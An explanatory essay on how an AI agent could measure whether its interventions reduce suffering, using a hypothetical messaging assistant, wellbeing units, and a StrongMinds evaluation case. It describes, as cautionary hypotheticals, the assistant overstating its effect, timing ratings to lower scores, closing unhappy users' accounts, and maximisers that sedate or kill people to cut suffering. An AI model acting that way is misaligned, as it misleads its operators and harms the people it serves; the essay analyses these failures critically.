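# How an AI agent could tell whether its interventions reduce suffering, and adapt when they do not

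## How an agent could know that it helped

To find out whether an action reduced suffering, someone has to check whether people's suffering fell and whether the action caused the fall. Hospitals, charities and governments have long worked on this problem. It now applies to AI agents (systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little human direction), because they give emotional support, advice and other help meant to leave someone better off. Such an agent needs some way to learn whether its help works, and to change course when it does not.

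A hypothetical messaging assistant supports 2,000 adults who enrol while in distress. It writes to them, answers when they write, suggests exercises and sometimes urges them to see a doctor. Every week it asks them to rate their distress from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The mean rating is 7.0 at enrolment and 5.5 eight weeks later. The assistant reports to its operator, the organisation that runs it, that it has cut its users' distress by 1.5 points, about a fifth, and that it will carry on as before.

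### Three ways the report can be wrong

The operator wants the agent to reduce suffering, which is the *target*. Nobody can observe suffering directly, so the assistant relies on a *proxy measure*, a number that stands in for the target. Here, that number is the weekly rating, which can improve when the user's life doesn't. One user has grown fond of the assistant and lowers the rating by a point to be kind. Another has started drinking in the evenings and feels calmer when she answers, while the rest of her life gets worse. The opposite can also happen. A man who has played down his troubles for years may go from 6 to 8 in the week he first describes them honestly, which could be the week he starts to get better. An agent that trusts a poor measure can therefore mistake failure for success, and will sometimes abandon things that work.

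Now suppose the rating is perfect. The fall of 1.5 points is then a real fall in suffering, and the assistant may still have had nothing to do with it. People tend to look for help in bad weeks, and many bad weeks pass. Over two months, some of 2,000 people will find a job, start a medication or make up with a sister. The operator therefore needs the *counterfactual*: what would have happened to the same people over the same eight weeks without the assistant. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the outcome with the assistant and that counterfactual outcome, usually averaged over the group. Counted as a reduction in distress, it is

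treatment effect = (mean rating at week eight without the assistant) − 5.5

If the mean would have stayed at 7.0 without the assistant, the effect is the full 1.5 points. If it would have fallen to 5.5, the effect is zero. If it would have fallen to 5.0, the assistant has left people half a point worse off, perhaps because they wrote to it on evenings when they would otherwise have called a friend. The assistant's chart of weekly means looks the same in all three cases.

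No one can observe the counterfactual, because the same person cannot both have the assistant and go without it. An evaluator has to estimate it from a *comparison group* of people who get no help or a different kind. If 4,000 people had applied and a lottery had given half of them a place at once and the rest a place eight weeks later, the people still waiting would form such a group. *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, a UK government guide updated in May 2026, classes this waiting-list design as strong and a simple before-and-after comparison like the assistant's as weaker, because "any number of factors could have influenced the measured change". The guide allows for rare cases in which nothing else could plausibly have produced the result. Pain that stops when a stone is taken out of a shoe is such a case, but a change in distress over two months could have many other causes.

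The same guide notes that perfect targeting can make an intervention hard to evaluate, because it leaves no equivalent people to compare with the recipients. As an agent gets better at reaching everyone who needs help, it therefore becomes harder for it to learn whether the help did any good.

Another error appears only once someone acts on the ratings. Suppose the operator tunes the assistant to do more of whatever comes before a low rating, which includes both good support and asking at a favourable time. Suppose also that people answer a full point lower straight after a warm exchange than they would the next morning. If the assistant comes to ask half of its users straight after a warm exchange instead of the next morning, the mean drops by 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 points, even though nobody has had a better week. This can happen without the assistant intending to deceive anyone, because the tuning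 keeps whatever lowers the ratings. Goodhart's law describes the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

Fixing one of these errors does little to fix the others. The lottery among 4,000 applicants would give a sound estimate of the assistant's effect on *ratings*. But if users have become more polite raters than the people on the waiting list, part of that effect is politeness, and the lottery cannot remove it. The QPIE guide makes a similar point, that even the best design fails when the data are poor. A good measure, however, does not show what would have happened without the assistant. And a measure that was sound in the first month may be much less sound by the sixth, after the assistant has had months of practice at improving its score.

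### The evaluation loop

An agent adapts by repeating a cycle in which it acts, someone measures how people fare, someone compares the result with what would have happened otherwise, and someone decides what to change before the agent acts again. Deliberate restraint is also an *intervention*. For example, an assistant might stay silent for a week in the hope that a user will turn to his family.

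Governments run a slower version of this. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, sets out a cycle of rationale, objective, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation and feedback. Monitoring means tracking how the success metrics change over time, and evaluation means finding out whether the intervention worked, for whom and why. By these definitions, the assistant did some monitoring and reported it as an evaluation, because it went from measuring to deciding without making the comparison.

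| Step | In the messaging assistant's case | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act | Send a message, suggest an exercise, or hold back on purpose | The agent, within limits the operator sets |
| Measure | Collect each user's distress rating every week | The agent, the operator's staff, or an outside researcher who contacts users directly |
| Compare | Set users' ratings against those of a comparison group | The agent, the operator's analysts, or an outsider with access to the raw ratings |
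| Decide | Keep, change or drop a way of helping | The agent for small matters such as wording, the operator for larger ones, an outside body if there is a risk of harm |
| Act again | Put the change into effect and log which users got which version | The agent, with the operator able to inspect the log |

The assistant could fill in every row itself. That would be the cheapest and fastest arrangement, but mistakes would probably last longest because the assistant would be assessing its own work. The operator can see some things the assistant may not, such as complaints and closed accounts, but it may want a favorable result to help sell a product or please a funder. Outsiders have less to gain from a favorable result, but they are slower, cost more, and know less about the users.

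In Britain, according to the *Magenta Book*, specialist analysts inside government typically design an evaluation with the people who run the intervention, then often contract independent specialists to collect and analyse the data. The stated reason for involving independent people, whether to do the work or to steer and review it, is credibility. The QPIE guide's worked example, a trial of energy-saving leaflets, adds a stricter condition that the person comparing the groups should ideally not know which group is which. An agent that remembers its conversations with every user would struggle to meet that condition unless someone else held the ratings.

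*Test and Learn*, a May 2026 annex to the *Magenta Book*, recommends small tests and rapid feedback while an intervention is still being developed. It also warns that teams who adapt as they go can lose track of which version produced the results, and can give early good results more weight than later mixed ones. To guard against this, it recommends writing down how the intervention should work, identifying the assumptions that most need testing, agreeing the decision criteria before testing begins, and documenting every change.

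For the messaging assistant, this might mean that the operator writes down, before week one, how much better users who receive breathing exercises must be doing by week eight for the exercises to stay. Without such a rule, the operator could nearly always find some week or group of users in which the exercises looked good. An assistant that can revise its approach after every message might go through hundreds of versions in eight weeks, while a government programme might go through a handful over several years. The log of versions therefore matters more for the assistant, as does the annex's other precaution of keeping exploratory testing separate from the later evaluation of whether the settled intervention works.

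### Where the question arises

Some writers want to make reducing suffering an explicit goal for AI systems. David Shapiro, an AI developer and author, proposed three "heuristic imperatives", or plain-language rules of thumb, for autonomous systems. An agent should reduce suffering, increase prosperity and increase understanding, and all three apply to the whole universe. Shapiro, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Framework for Autonomous Cognitive Entities*, put these imperatives at the top of a six-layer design for an autonomous agent. They chose "reduce" over "minimize" to convey balance and leave room for trade-offs.

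The other two goals are there partly to limit how the agent reduces suffering. On the homepage of his earlier Raven AGI project, Shapiro conceded that an agent whose only goal was to reduce suffering could conclude that the best method is to eradicate all life. Raven therefore had to satisfy all three goals with every action, and mass extinction would fail the prosperity goal. But when someone posted the imperatives on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Use these three heuristic imperatives to solve alignment*, one commenter imagined a prosperous, all-knowing AI with no people left, "hence zero suffering". Another thought the imperatives were a reasonable starting point for present-day AI but still "thoroughly insufficient".

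A plainer objection came when Shapiro introduced the term on OpenAI's community forum, in *What is a heuristic imperative?*. A reader asked what "suffering" and "prosperity" meant, and pointed out that every politician might endorse both aims and do nothing. One reply was that ChatGPT-4 already had a far more nuanced understanding of the matter than either party to the discussion. This is partly right, since language models handle the word "suffering" competently in most of the ways people use it, and a designer may not need to define it for them. But an agent also needs evidence of its effects, because a model could discuss suffering as well as any philosopher without knowing whether the messages it sent left anyone better off.

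Evidence is harder to get when the goal is broad. The GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* extends the duty to reduce suffering to all sentient beings, including animals, which cannot give weekly ratings. It also adds prosperity and understanding as goals, so the agent needs measures of those too, and a rule for cases in which one outcome improves while another gets worse.

The preview of Shapiro's book *Benevolent By Design* calls for a machine that holds itself morally accountable and "will self-correct indefinitely". In the 2023 design, the top layer compares the agent's conduct with its principles and mission. But that layer takes input only from the agent's other layers, so all its information about a person's suffering comes through the parts of the agent it evaluates. It could catch a plan that plainly contradicts the goal, but it could not tell a real improvement from an apparent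 one any better than the messaging assistant could.

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) draw a similar goal from Buddhist sources in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*. Their four principles for AI include "boundless care", which is meant to motivate the universal reduction of suffering, and mindfulness, by which the system monitors itself and corrects subgoals as they emerge. When they prompted GPT-4o to reflect on the principles, its score improved on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely a model responds to hazardous requests. This result is evidence about the model's answers, but it doesn't show whether anyone who received them would suffer less.

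AI Digest has already given agents such goals in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models pursue a shared goal. In October 2025 it told them to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and a later goal was "Reduce Global Suffering as Much as You Can". According to AI Digest's account, which an AI model wrote and which may contain inaccuracies, the agents put a website called the Help Kit online within eleven minutes of starting on the second goal. Over five days they produced fourteen pages of harm-reduction advice on topics such as extreme heat and naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. To learn whether those pages reduced any suffering, the agents would have to know who read them, what the readers then did, and what the same readers would have done otherwise. For example, a person looking for advice on heatstroke might well have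 found one of the sources the kit cites instead.

The amount of money an agent raises can be a misleading measure of its skill. Tekofsky reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity in one year and only $510 in the next, although the later agents were much more capable. The audience had been the chief source of donations, and Tekofsky's main explanation for the drop is that fewer people were excited to follow along. Humans could no longer join the agents' chat, and the novelty had worn off. An agent that judged itself by the money raised would have concluded that it was getting worse, and might have abandoned methods that were in fact better.

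The question also arises on a smaller scale, with real users, for products that offer emotional support. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who completed mental health measures while using Ash, a purpose-built chatbot from the company Slingshot, between May and September 2025. The word "reduces" in the title implies that the chatbot caused the improvement, but the study had no control group. A newsletter commentary, The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, points out that 36.4% of the users were taking psychiatric medication and 23.9% were in psychotherapy, with an unknown overlap, so no one can isolate the chatbot's contribution. Users who were active on more days had a larger fall in depression. This might mean that using the chatbot more does more good,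 but it might equally mean that people who are recovering find it easier to keep up a daily habit. The amount of use did not predict any improvement in anxiety.

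## Choosing a measure of suffering

Even with a control group, Hull and colleagues would have had to defend their choice to target a lower depression score. Anyone who builds an agent to reduce suffering also has to choose a target before deciding what unit to measure it in and how to collect the data.

### What the agent should aim at

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain, so only felt experience counts. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person living it gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people even if they neither enjoy nor want them. Social scientists often use a fourth candidate, life satisfaction, which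 is a person's overall judgement of their own life.

Felt experience, life ratings, fulfilled desires and objective goods mostly rise and fall together, but they diverge in Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment. Someone plugs into a machine that gives them, for the rest of their life, whatever experiences they value most, such as writing a great novel. They don't know they are on it. Their felt experience is superb, and if a researcher could reach them, they would probably rate their life close to 10 out of 10. But their central desire was to actually write a novel, and they haven't. They also lack achievements and real friends, which appear on most lists of objective goods.

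A messaging assistant could produce a milder version of this. Suppose a lonely man comes to believe the assistant loves him. He feels better every evening and is more satisfied with his life, even though he most wants someone to love him and nobody does.

Hedonists can reply to Nozick that people get more pleasure from reading or games when they care about them for their own sake. This would explain why nearly everyone believes that real achievements matter, without requiring the belief to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry does not resolve the dispute. A designer can't wait for philosophers to settle it, but can pick a target on which the theories disagree least. Severe suffering is a good candidate, because a woman in agony feels terrible, would judge her week a bad one, wants the pain to stop, and can do little with her friendships or her mind while it lasts.

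### What a perfect maximiser would do

One way to test a candidate measure is to imagine an agent that can push it to its best possible value by any means, and then ask whether anyone would want the result. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (Aliman and Kester, 2019) collects some well-known examples of results people would not want. An agent told to make people happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, or lobotomise everyone.

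The other candidate measures do no better. An agent that maximised life satisfaction could persuade people that they never had any reason to expect more. One that maximised satisfied desires could get people addicted to a drug like the one in an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The drug gives no pleasure, but the addict badly wants it every morning and always gets it, so the number of satisfied desires rises daily. An agent that maximised objective goods might force books and companions on people who want neither. Some philosophers avoid this by counting a good only when the person also enjoys or wants it.

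Aliman and Kester consider a richer definition of wellbeing with five elements (positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement) and find that it would probably rule out the electrodes and the lobotomies. It would not rule out killing everybody, because the statement that all people flourish is true when there are no people.

R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958) raised this problem for suffering in particular. Karl Popper had proposed that ethics should aim to minimize avoidable suffering for all rather than maximize happiness. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying, so using the weapon would certainly reduce suffering, and on Popper's principle the ruler would have a duty to use it.

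The arithmetic shows why better measurement would not help:

total suffering = the sum, over every person and every moment, of how badly that person suffers at that moment

No term in this sum is below zero, so the lowest possible total is zero. An agent can make some of a woman's terms smaller by helping her, but it can delete all her remaining terms by killing her painlessly, or set them to zero by keeping her sedated. Ordinary help can almost never lower the total as much, because a person who goes on living will have toothache, bereavements and bad nights.

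Popper also held two principles that Smart summarised as tolerating the tolerant and opposing tyranny. Smart replied that these would conflict with the duty to reduce suffering, and that anyone who took that duty seriously would have to override them. He thought aiming at happiness did better, since the ruler's weapon would also destroy all the enjoyment in people's lives. Knutsson (2019) disputes that this is much of an advantage, because under traditional utilitarianism an agent should kill everyone if it could replace them with beings who had slightly more wellbeing in total. Counting happiness therefore changes which killings raise the score, but does not rule them all out.

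A designer can block the replacement by fixing the population, which means listing the people whose outcomes count at the start and never removing anyone. Happy people created later would not improve the score, because they are not on the list. For the messaging assistant, the list is the 2,000 people who enrolled. Without it, the assistant could improve its score by removing its unhappiest users. Suppose that in week eight the mean distress rating is 5.5, and 200 users rate theirs at 9. If the assistant closed those 200 accounts, the mean would fall by 0.4 points to (2,000 × 5.5 − 200 × 9) ÷ 1,800 = 5.1, although nobody would be better off.

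But a fixed list doesn't stop the agent from lowering the total by sedating users, since a sedated user stays on the list with a distress score of zero. It also leaves open how to record a death. If a dead user is scored as zero, killing still lowers the total. If the operator records death as a 10 for every remaining week, killing becomes the worst possible result, but the agent then has a reason to keep a dying man alive at a distress score of 9 against his wishes.

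Designers can deal with these cases through side constraints, rules that forbid certain means even when they would improve the score. They might forbid the assistant to harm a user, to encourage sedation without a doctor's agreement and the user's consent, or to close an account to improve its results. These rules cover only what the designers thought of. The designers also have to decide whether failing to act counts as harm (for example, not urging a man with chest pain to call an ambulance), and how much weight to give consent when the agent asking for it is very persuasive.

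### Units: health, satisfaction and hours of pain

Health economists have two standard units. Collins's *How do we value wellbeing?* describes a *QALY*, or quality-adjusted life year, as the value of one year in full health. A year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. A *DALY*, or disability-adjusted life year, is one year of healthy life lost to early death or to living with a health condition. Each condition has a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), so curing a condition with a weight of 0.2 that would have lasted five years averts 0.2 × 5 = 1 DALY. Both units measure health, so they can miss a good deal of suffering, such as the loneliness of a widow who isn't ill.

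A *WELLBY*, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0 to 10 scale, for one year. The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* recommends valuing it at about £13,000. That figure comes from a range whose low end is based on the official value of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and whose high end is based on research on what people would pay for more life satisfaction.

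Suppose that the messaging assistant raises its users' life satisfaction by 0.6 points. If the gain lasts for the eight weeks and then vanishes, each user gets

0.6 × 8/52 = 0.09 WELLBYs

A 0.6-point gain in life satisfaction is about 0.09 WELLBYs per user if it lasts only the eight weeks measured (0.6 × 8/52), and 0.6 if it lasts a full year. Across 2,000 users, the totals are about 185 and 1,200 WELLBYs. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the benefit per user is worth either £1,200 or £7,800, and eight weeks of data aren't enough to tell which.

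The total also doesn't show who gained. A mean gain of 0.6 points could come from everyone improving by 0.6, or from 200 people improving by 6 and the other 1,800 not changing. Both give the same number of WELLBYs, but someone who cares most about severe suffering would much prefer the second. For this reason, the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a guide for national statistics offices, recommends publishing the share of people beyond a stated threshold as well as the mean.

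Adding up WELLBYs also assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. Suppose one man's distress falls from 9 to 8 and another's from 4 to 2.5. The second man's rating fell more. But if real suffering grows with the square of the rating, the first man's suffering fell by 81 − 64 = 17 units and the second's by only 16 − 6.25 = 9.75. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether suffering grows this way. The economists Bond and Lang raised a similar objection to happiness research in 2019. In an annex to its guidelines, the OECD (2025) cites several rebuttals and concludes that wellbeing ratings remain meaningful, partly because they correlate with outcomes that matter to policy. That correlation is a good reason to keep using the ratings, but it doesn't show that the steps are equal.

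The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that works mainly on farmed animals, avoids the problem by counting time. Its method, which *Cumulative Pain* (2022) describes, estimates how long an individual spends in each of four intensities of pain. "Pain" here covers any felt state that is unpleasant, including fear and frustration. The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Pain Intensity Categories* define the levels by how far the pain takes over:

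| Intensity | What it does to the sufferer |
| --- | --- |
| Annoying | The sufferer can ignore it most of the time and carries on as usual |
| Hurtful | It is on the sufferer's mind most of the time; routine tasks continue, but less well |
| Disabling | It takes priority over almost everything and prevents most enjoyment |
| Excruciating | The sufferer would not normally tolerate it for more than a few seconds |

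To compare two hours of disabling pain with forty hours of annoying pain, someone has to decide how many times worse an hour of disabling pain is. If this weight is 10, the two hours count as 20 hours of annoying pain, so the forty hours are worse. If it is 50, they count as 100, so the two hours are worse. The ranking flips at a weight of 20 (40 ÷ 2). The Welfare Footprint Institute recommends this kind of break-even calculation in its *Frequently asked questions* for people who need a ranking. It publishes the hours in each category separately because it knows of no evidence that would fix the weights. An agent that optimises one number still needs weights, so its operator should choose them openly and check which decisions would change under different ones.

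### Instruments

The simplest measure is a single rating. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) has three, which take about a minute to answer. They ask how satisfied people are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how much pain they have felt on average over the past seven days. The pain question is meant to cover both emotional and physical pain, so it is close to a question about suffering. But the OECD asks statistics offices to test whether people outside clinics understand it to include both.

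Small changes in how someone asks about wellbeing can affect the answers. The OECD advises against asking wellbeing questions straight after anything that stirs strong emotion. The assistant goes against this advice whenever it asks for a rating at the end of a warm exchange. People also give higher ratings by phone than in person, and they tend to give lower ones online, though that difference may be small. If the operator moved its users from calls to text messages in week four, the effect of the switch could look like a change in distress.

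Memory is another source of error. The OECD recommends asking about the last 24 hours or less, to learn how people felt rather than how they remember feeling. Because a single day may be atypical, it advises against using its questions about yesterday's feelings with fewer than 2,000 respondents, and prefers 5,000. Repeated momentary sampling avoids relying on one day by prompting the same people at random moments over days or weeks to say how they feel right now. It comes closest to measuring felt experience, but the prompts are a nuisance, and people may be least likely to answer in their worst moments.

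Clinical questionnaires measure symptoms. The PHQ-9, a common one for depression, has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 27. Researchers often treat about five points as the smallest change that matters to a patient, although the right figure depends on how depressed the patient was at the start. If a user goes from feeling hopeless and sleeping badly nearly every day to doing so on several days, their scores on those two questions fall from 3 to 1, and their total falls by four points, just short of the usual threshold. The two-week window works well for persistent low mood, but if the assistant gave the PHQ-9 every week, consecutive scores would cover overlapping periods.

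Behavioural and physiological measures don't depend on what people choose to report. An operator could look at whether users sleep, go to work and see friends. Such signs are hard to fake out of politeness but easy to misread, since a user who stops writing to the agent may have recovered or given up. Heart rate and sweating mostly track arousal, which rises during both a panic attack and a run.

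An agent that talks to people all day could use a language model to estimate their distress from their messages, without asking them anything. The OECD tells surveyors never to accept one household member's answers about another's wellbeing, and a model's estimate has the same weakness because it comes from an observer. To validate the model, the operator would have to compare its estimates with ratings that new users gave separately, and check that the estimates follow changes in each person over time. A model could agree well with ratings across 2,000 people by learning who is usually gloomy, and still miss every good or bad week.

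Rare events are even harder to measure. Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 users are in crisis in a given week, and that the model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the others. It raises 80 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so only about 30% are correct. That may be accurate enough to prompt a check by a human, but the number of alarms would be a poor estimate of how many people are in crisis. The assistant can also skew the model's results if it teaches users to describe their feelings in calm, therapeutic language, because their messages will look less distressed even if the users feel no better.

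### Reporting shift and other errors

Whatever the instrument, what the operator sees is

observed change = real change + reporting shift + noise

*Noise* is random variation, such as a higher rating because of a headache that day. A measure with little noise is *reliable*: it gives nearly the same result twice when nothing has changed. A *reporting shift* is a change in people's answers that doesn't reflect a change in how they are doing. It may come from *social desirability*, the wish to give an answer that looks good or pleases whoever asks, or from new standards. Someone who meets others in a far worse state may start to rate her own suffering a 5 instead of a 7, while someone who learns to recognise anxiety may start to rate hers higher. An agent might also cause a reporting shift on purpose.

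Suppose that by week eight, 60% of the assistant's users lower their ratings by a point out of kindness. The observed fall of 1.5 points then combines a real fall of 0.9 and a reporting shift of 0.6. Suppose also that the ratings of a user whose life is not changing vary from week to week with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. The difference between two such ratings has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1, so a fall of 1.5 for a single user could easily be chance. Averaged over 2,000 users, the noise shrinks to 2.1 ÷ √2,000, or about 0.05 points. The reporting shift does not shrink, because kindness lowers the ratings of everyone it affects. Adding users would therefore only make the operator more confident in the inflated figure of 1.5. An assistant that adapts to each person separately cannot average out the noise across users, so it could spend weeks reacting to chance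 variation, such as a headache on the day of a rating.

Comparisons between groups need *measurement invariance*, which means that the same answer stands for the same level of distress in each group and at each time. If older users always answer a point lower than equally distressed younger users, changes in the two groups' ratings are still comparable, because the constant difference cancels out. But if older users only use the range from 4 to 7, a one-point change in their ratings stands for a larger change in distress than it does for someone who uses the whole scale. Researchers can test for invariance in a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, but not in a single rating, because the test checks whether the questions relate to one another in the same way in both groups.

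The operator can partly correct for reporting shift in two ways. It can have someone unconnected with the assistant collect the ratings, which should make users less likely to adjust them out of kindness. It can also give users the same description of a fictional person's week at enrolment and again in week eight, and ask them to rate that person's distress each time. If the average rating drops from 7.0 to 6.4, users' standards have probably moved by about 0.6 points. This second check would not detect politeness, because users have no reason to be polite about a fictional person.

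The messaging assistant might reasonably use the weekly distress rating, collected outside the chat at a fixed time, along with the PHQ-9 and the life satisfaction question at enrolment and in week eight. The operator would publish the share of users at 7 or above alongside the mean, and use text inference only to decide whom to check on. When the measures disagree, somebody should find out why before the agent changes anything.

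### Those who cannot answer

An agent that counted only WELLBYs from people's own answers would leave out the suffering of babies, people with advanced dementia and animals, who can't give ratings. The Welfare Footprint Institute accepts that no method gives direct access to an animal's feelings. It infers them from how far the animal's behaviour changes, its physiology, whether painkillers restore normal behaviour, and what evolution would lead one to expect. Assessors mark each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each possible intensity of the feeling, and then give each intensity a probability.

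A lame dog might still eat but stop playing, then play again after a painkiller. An assessor might estimate a 70% chance that the dog's pain is hurtful, a 20% chance that it is disabling and a 10% chance that it is annoying. The assessor would then record ten hours of lameness as seven hours of hurtful pain, two of disabling pain and one of annoying pain. For a whole population, the assessor multiplies these figures by the share of dogs that are lame.

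The probabilities are judgements, and their meaning is ambiguous. The 20% may mean that one dog in five is in disabling pain, or that the assessor is 20% sure that all of them are. The institute says the available data seldom allow anyone to separate the two. Behaviour can also mislead, since prey animals often hide pain and a sedated animal may lie quietly even if it is still in pain. An agent that aimed to reduce visible disruption could do so with sedatives, so evidence from painkillers, which act on the pain itself, deserves extra weight.

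### A case: how much good does StrongMinds do?

The charity StrongMinds runs group therapy for depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, led by community health workers without specialist training. The Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by the WELLBYs they produce, has estimated StrongMinds' effect four times since 2021. Its benchmark is GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. By early 2023 the institute estimated that StrongMinds produced 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, about nine times as many as GiveDirectly. In March 2023 GiveWell, another charity evaluator, reviewed that estimate line by line and gave its own best guesses alongside it.

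| Step | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial effect on depression, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra discounts for social desirability, publication bias and weaker results outside trials | none | 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.51 |
| Multiplier for how long the effect lasts | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Multiplier for benefits to the rest of the household | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | 2.17 | 1.56 |
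| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |
| Ratio to cash transfers | 9.2 | 2.3 |

Both columns start from the same effect on depression. One large gap between them comes from the household multiplier. The institute had assumed, based on three studies, that each of about five relatives gained 53% as much as the person in therapy. Two of the studies concerned women or other caregivers looking after seriously ill children, who may depend on a carer's mood more than most relatives do. In the third, the parents' depression had got worse, and when a blogger pointed this out, the institute agreed that the 53% should be 38%. GiveWell guessed 15%. It also applied a discount of a fifth for social desirability to try to remove a reporting shift from therapy studies, and it says that this and its other discounts are subjective.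 Its estimates range from 0.4 times cash in the pessimistic version to 7.5 times in the optimistic one.

For its third version, later in 2023, the institute used a systematic review of 74 studies and paid more attention to publication bias and to how many sessions people attended. The estimate fell to 30 WELLBYs per $1,000, a little under four times the estimate for cash transfers. The fourth version, *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024), raised it to 40, or 5.3 times cash, after adding many small studies, dropping studies with a high risk of bias, and changing how the sources of evidence were weighted.

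The rise from 30 to 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 does not show that the therapy works better than the institute had thought. McGuire and colleagues put the benefit at 1.80 WELLBYs per client, 86% below the earlier estimate of 13.2 and in line with GiveWell's guess of 1.8. StrongMinds still looks good because they put the cost at only $44.56 per client. At the old cost of $170, the same benefit would give about 11 WELLBYs per $1,000, or 1.4 times as many as cash transfers. An agent that tracked only its cost-effectiveness could miss a large fall in how much it helps each person if its cost per person also fell.

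The current ratio also depends heavily on how much weight one trial gets. The trial, the only randomised test of a StrongMinds programme, found a very small effect, and McGuire and colleagues gave it 20% of the weight. With all the weight on that trial, the estimate would drop to 6.95 WELLBYs per $1,000, just below cash at 7.55. If the estimate is a simple weighted average, the other sources must imply about 48, and giving the trial half the weight would produce about 28, or 3.7 times cash. McGuire and colleagues argue that the trial is weak evidence about the charity's present work because it was a 2019 pilot with adolescents, run through a partner organisation with inexperienced youth facilitators, and 44% of participants attended no sessions. These are good reasons to give the trial less weight, but they don't determine how much less.

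In 2025 The Unjournal, which organises public peer review, published two anonymous evaluations of the fourth version. Both were favourable overall, but one evaluator objected to "somewhat arbitrary analytical choices", including the cutoff for excluding extreme results. The Happier Lives Institute replied in *Public response to The Unjournal's evaluation of our psychotherapy report* (2025) that nobody can recommend a charity without making such choices, and that excluding the extreme results had lowered its estimate. The same evaluator suspected the institute of optimism because, across 19 estimates by several organisations, its own were about 25 WELLBYs per $1,000 higher than the others. The institute replied that it deliberately looks for the most cost-effective charities, while the others mostly assess charities in rich countries, and that a fair test would need several organisations to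 evaluate the same charity. GiveWell's table comes close to such a test for StrongMinds. It suggests that the institute's early versions overestimated the benefit per client, and that most of the overestimate had gone by 2024.

The other evaluator wanted clear rules for adjustments, applied the same way to every charity, and the institute agreed that this would be better. The rules that the messaging assistant's operator writes down before week one should also cover conversion rates. If the assistant waited until week eight to choose between the two rates in the table, it could raise its reported benefit by 39% without any change in how its users were doing.

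## Separating the agent's effect from other changes

After choosing how to measure distress, the operator still has to find out how much of the fall from 7.0 to 5.5 the assistant caused. For each user, let Y(1) be the distress rating she would give in week eight with the assistant, and Y(0) the rating she would give that week without it. The assistant's effect on her is Y(1) − Y(0), and a negative number means the assistant reduced her distress.

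She either has the assistant that week or goes without it, so nobody ever sees both ratings. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and described two ways round it. One is to assume that nothing else is changing, which is safe enough for a stone in a shoe but not for distress over two months. The other way is to give up on individual effects and estimate their average:

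average treatment effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E is the average over everyone in the population. The right-hand side is useful because we can estimate its two averages from different groups of people, as long as the groups are otherwise alike on average. Random assignment makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences.

### A trial of the messaging assistant

Suppose the 2,000 people had all applied at once, and a random number generator had given 1,000 of them the assistant immediately and asked the other 1,000 to wait eight weeks. Both groups start at 7.0. In week eight the assisted group averages 5.5 and the waiting group 6.1, so

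estimated effect = 5.5 − 6.1 = −0.6

The assisted group would have improved by about 0.9 points anyway. The assistant caused two-fifths of the 1.5 points it reported.

The draw might have put slightly more resilient people in one group. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error (the typical size of such an accident) is

√(2²/1,000 + 2²/1,000) = 0.09

and the 95% interval is −0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.09, or −0.78 to −0.42. So the assistant very probably helps its users' ratings, and it very probably does not help by anything like 1.5 points.

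An average effect of −0.6 could mean that every user's score fell by 0.6 points, or that half the users' scores fell by 3 points while the other half's rose by 1.8. The operator can look for differences between kinds of user, but the groups soon become too small for precise estimates. If it splits the trial into four equal age bands, the standard error in each band doubles to 0.18, and the difference between an effect of −0.6 in one band and −0.3 in another could easily be due to chance.

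### Why people improve without help

Much of the 0.9 points probably comes from people enrolling in bad weeks. Statisticians call the result *regression to the mean*: people picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time. Suppose that the people who might use the assistant average 4.0 over a year, and that two ratings from the same person eight weeks apart have a correlation of 0.8. A group that averages 7.0 at enrolment should then average about

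4.0 + 0.8 × (7.0 − 4.0) = 6.4

eight weeks later, even if nobody helps them. That would account for 0.6 of the 0.9 points. Some of it is real recovery from a bad patch, and some is noise, such as a row with a landlord on the morning someone signed up. The other 0.3 must have some further cause, such as the end of an exam season, or a doctor's appointment that people made because they had finally decided to get help.

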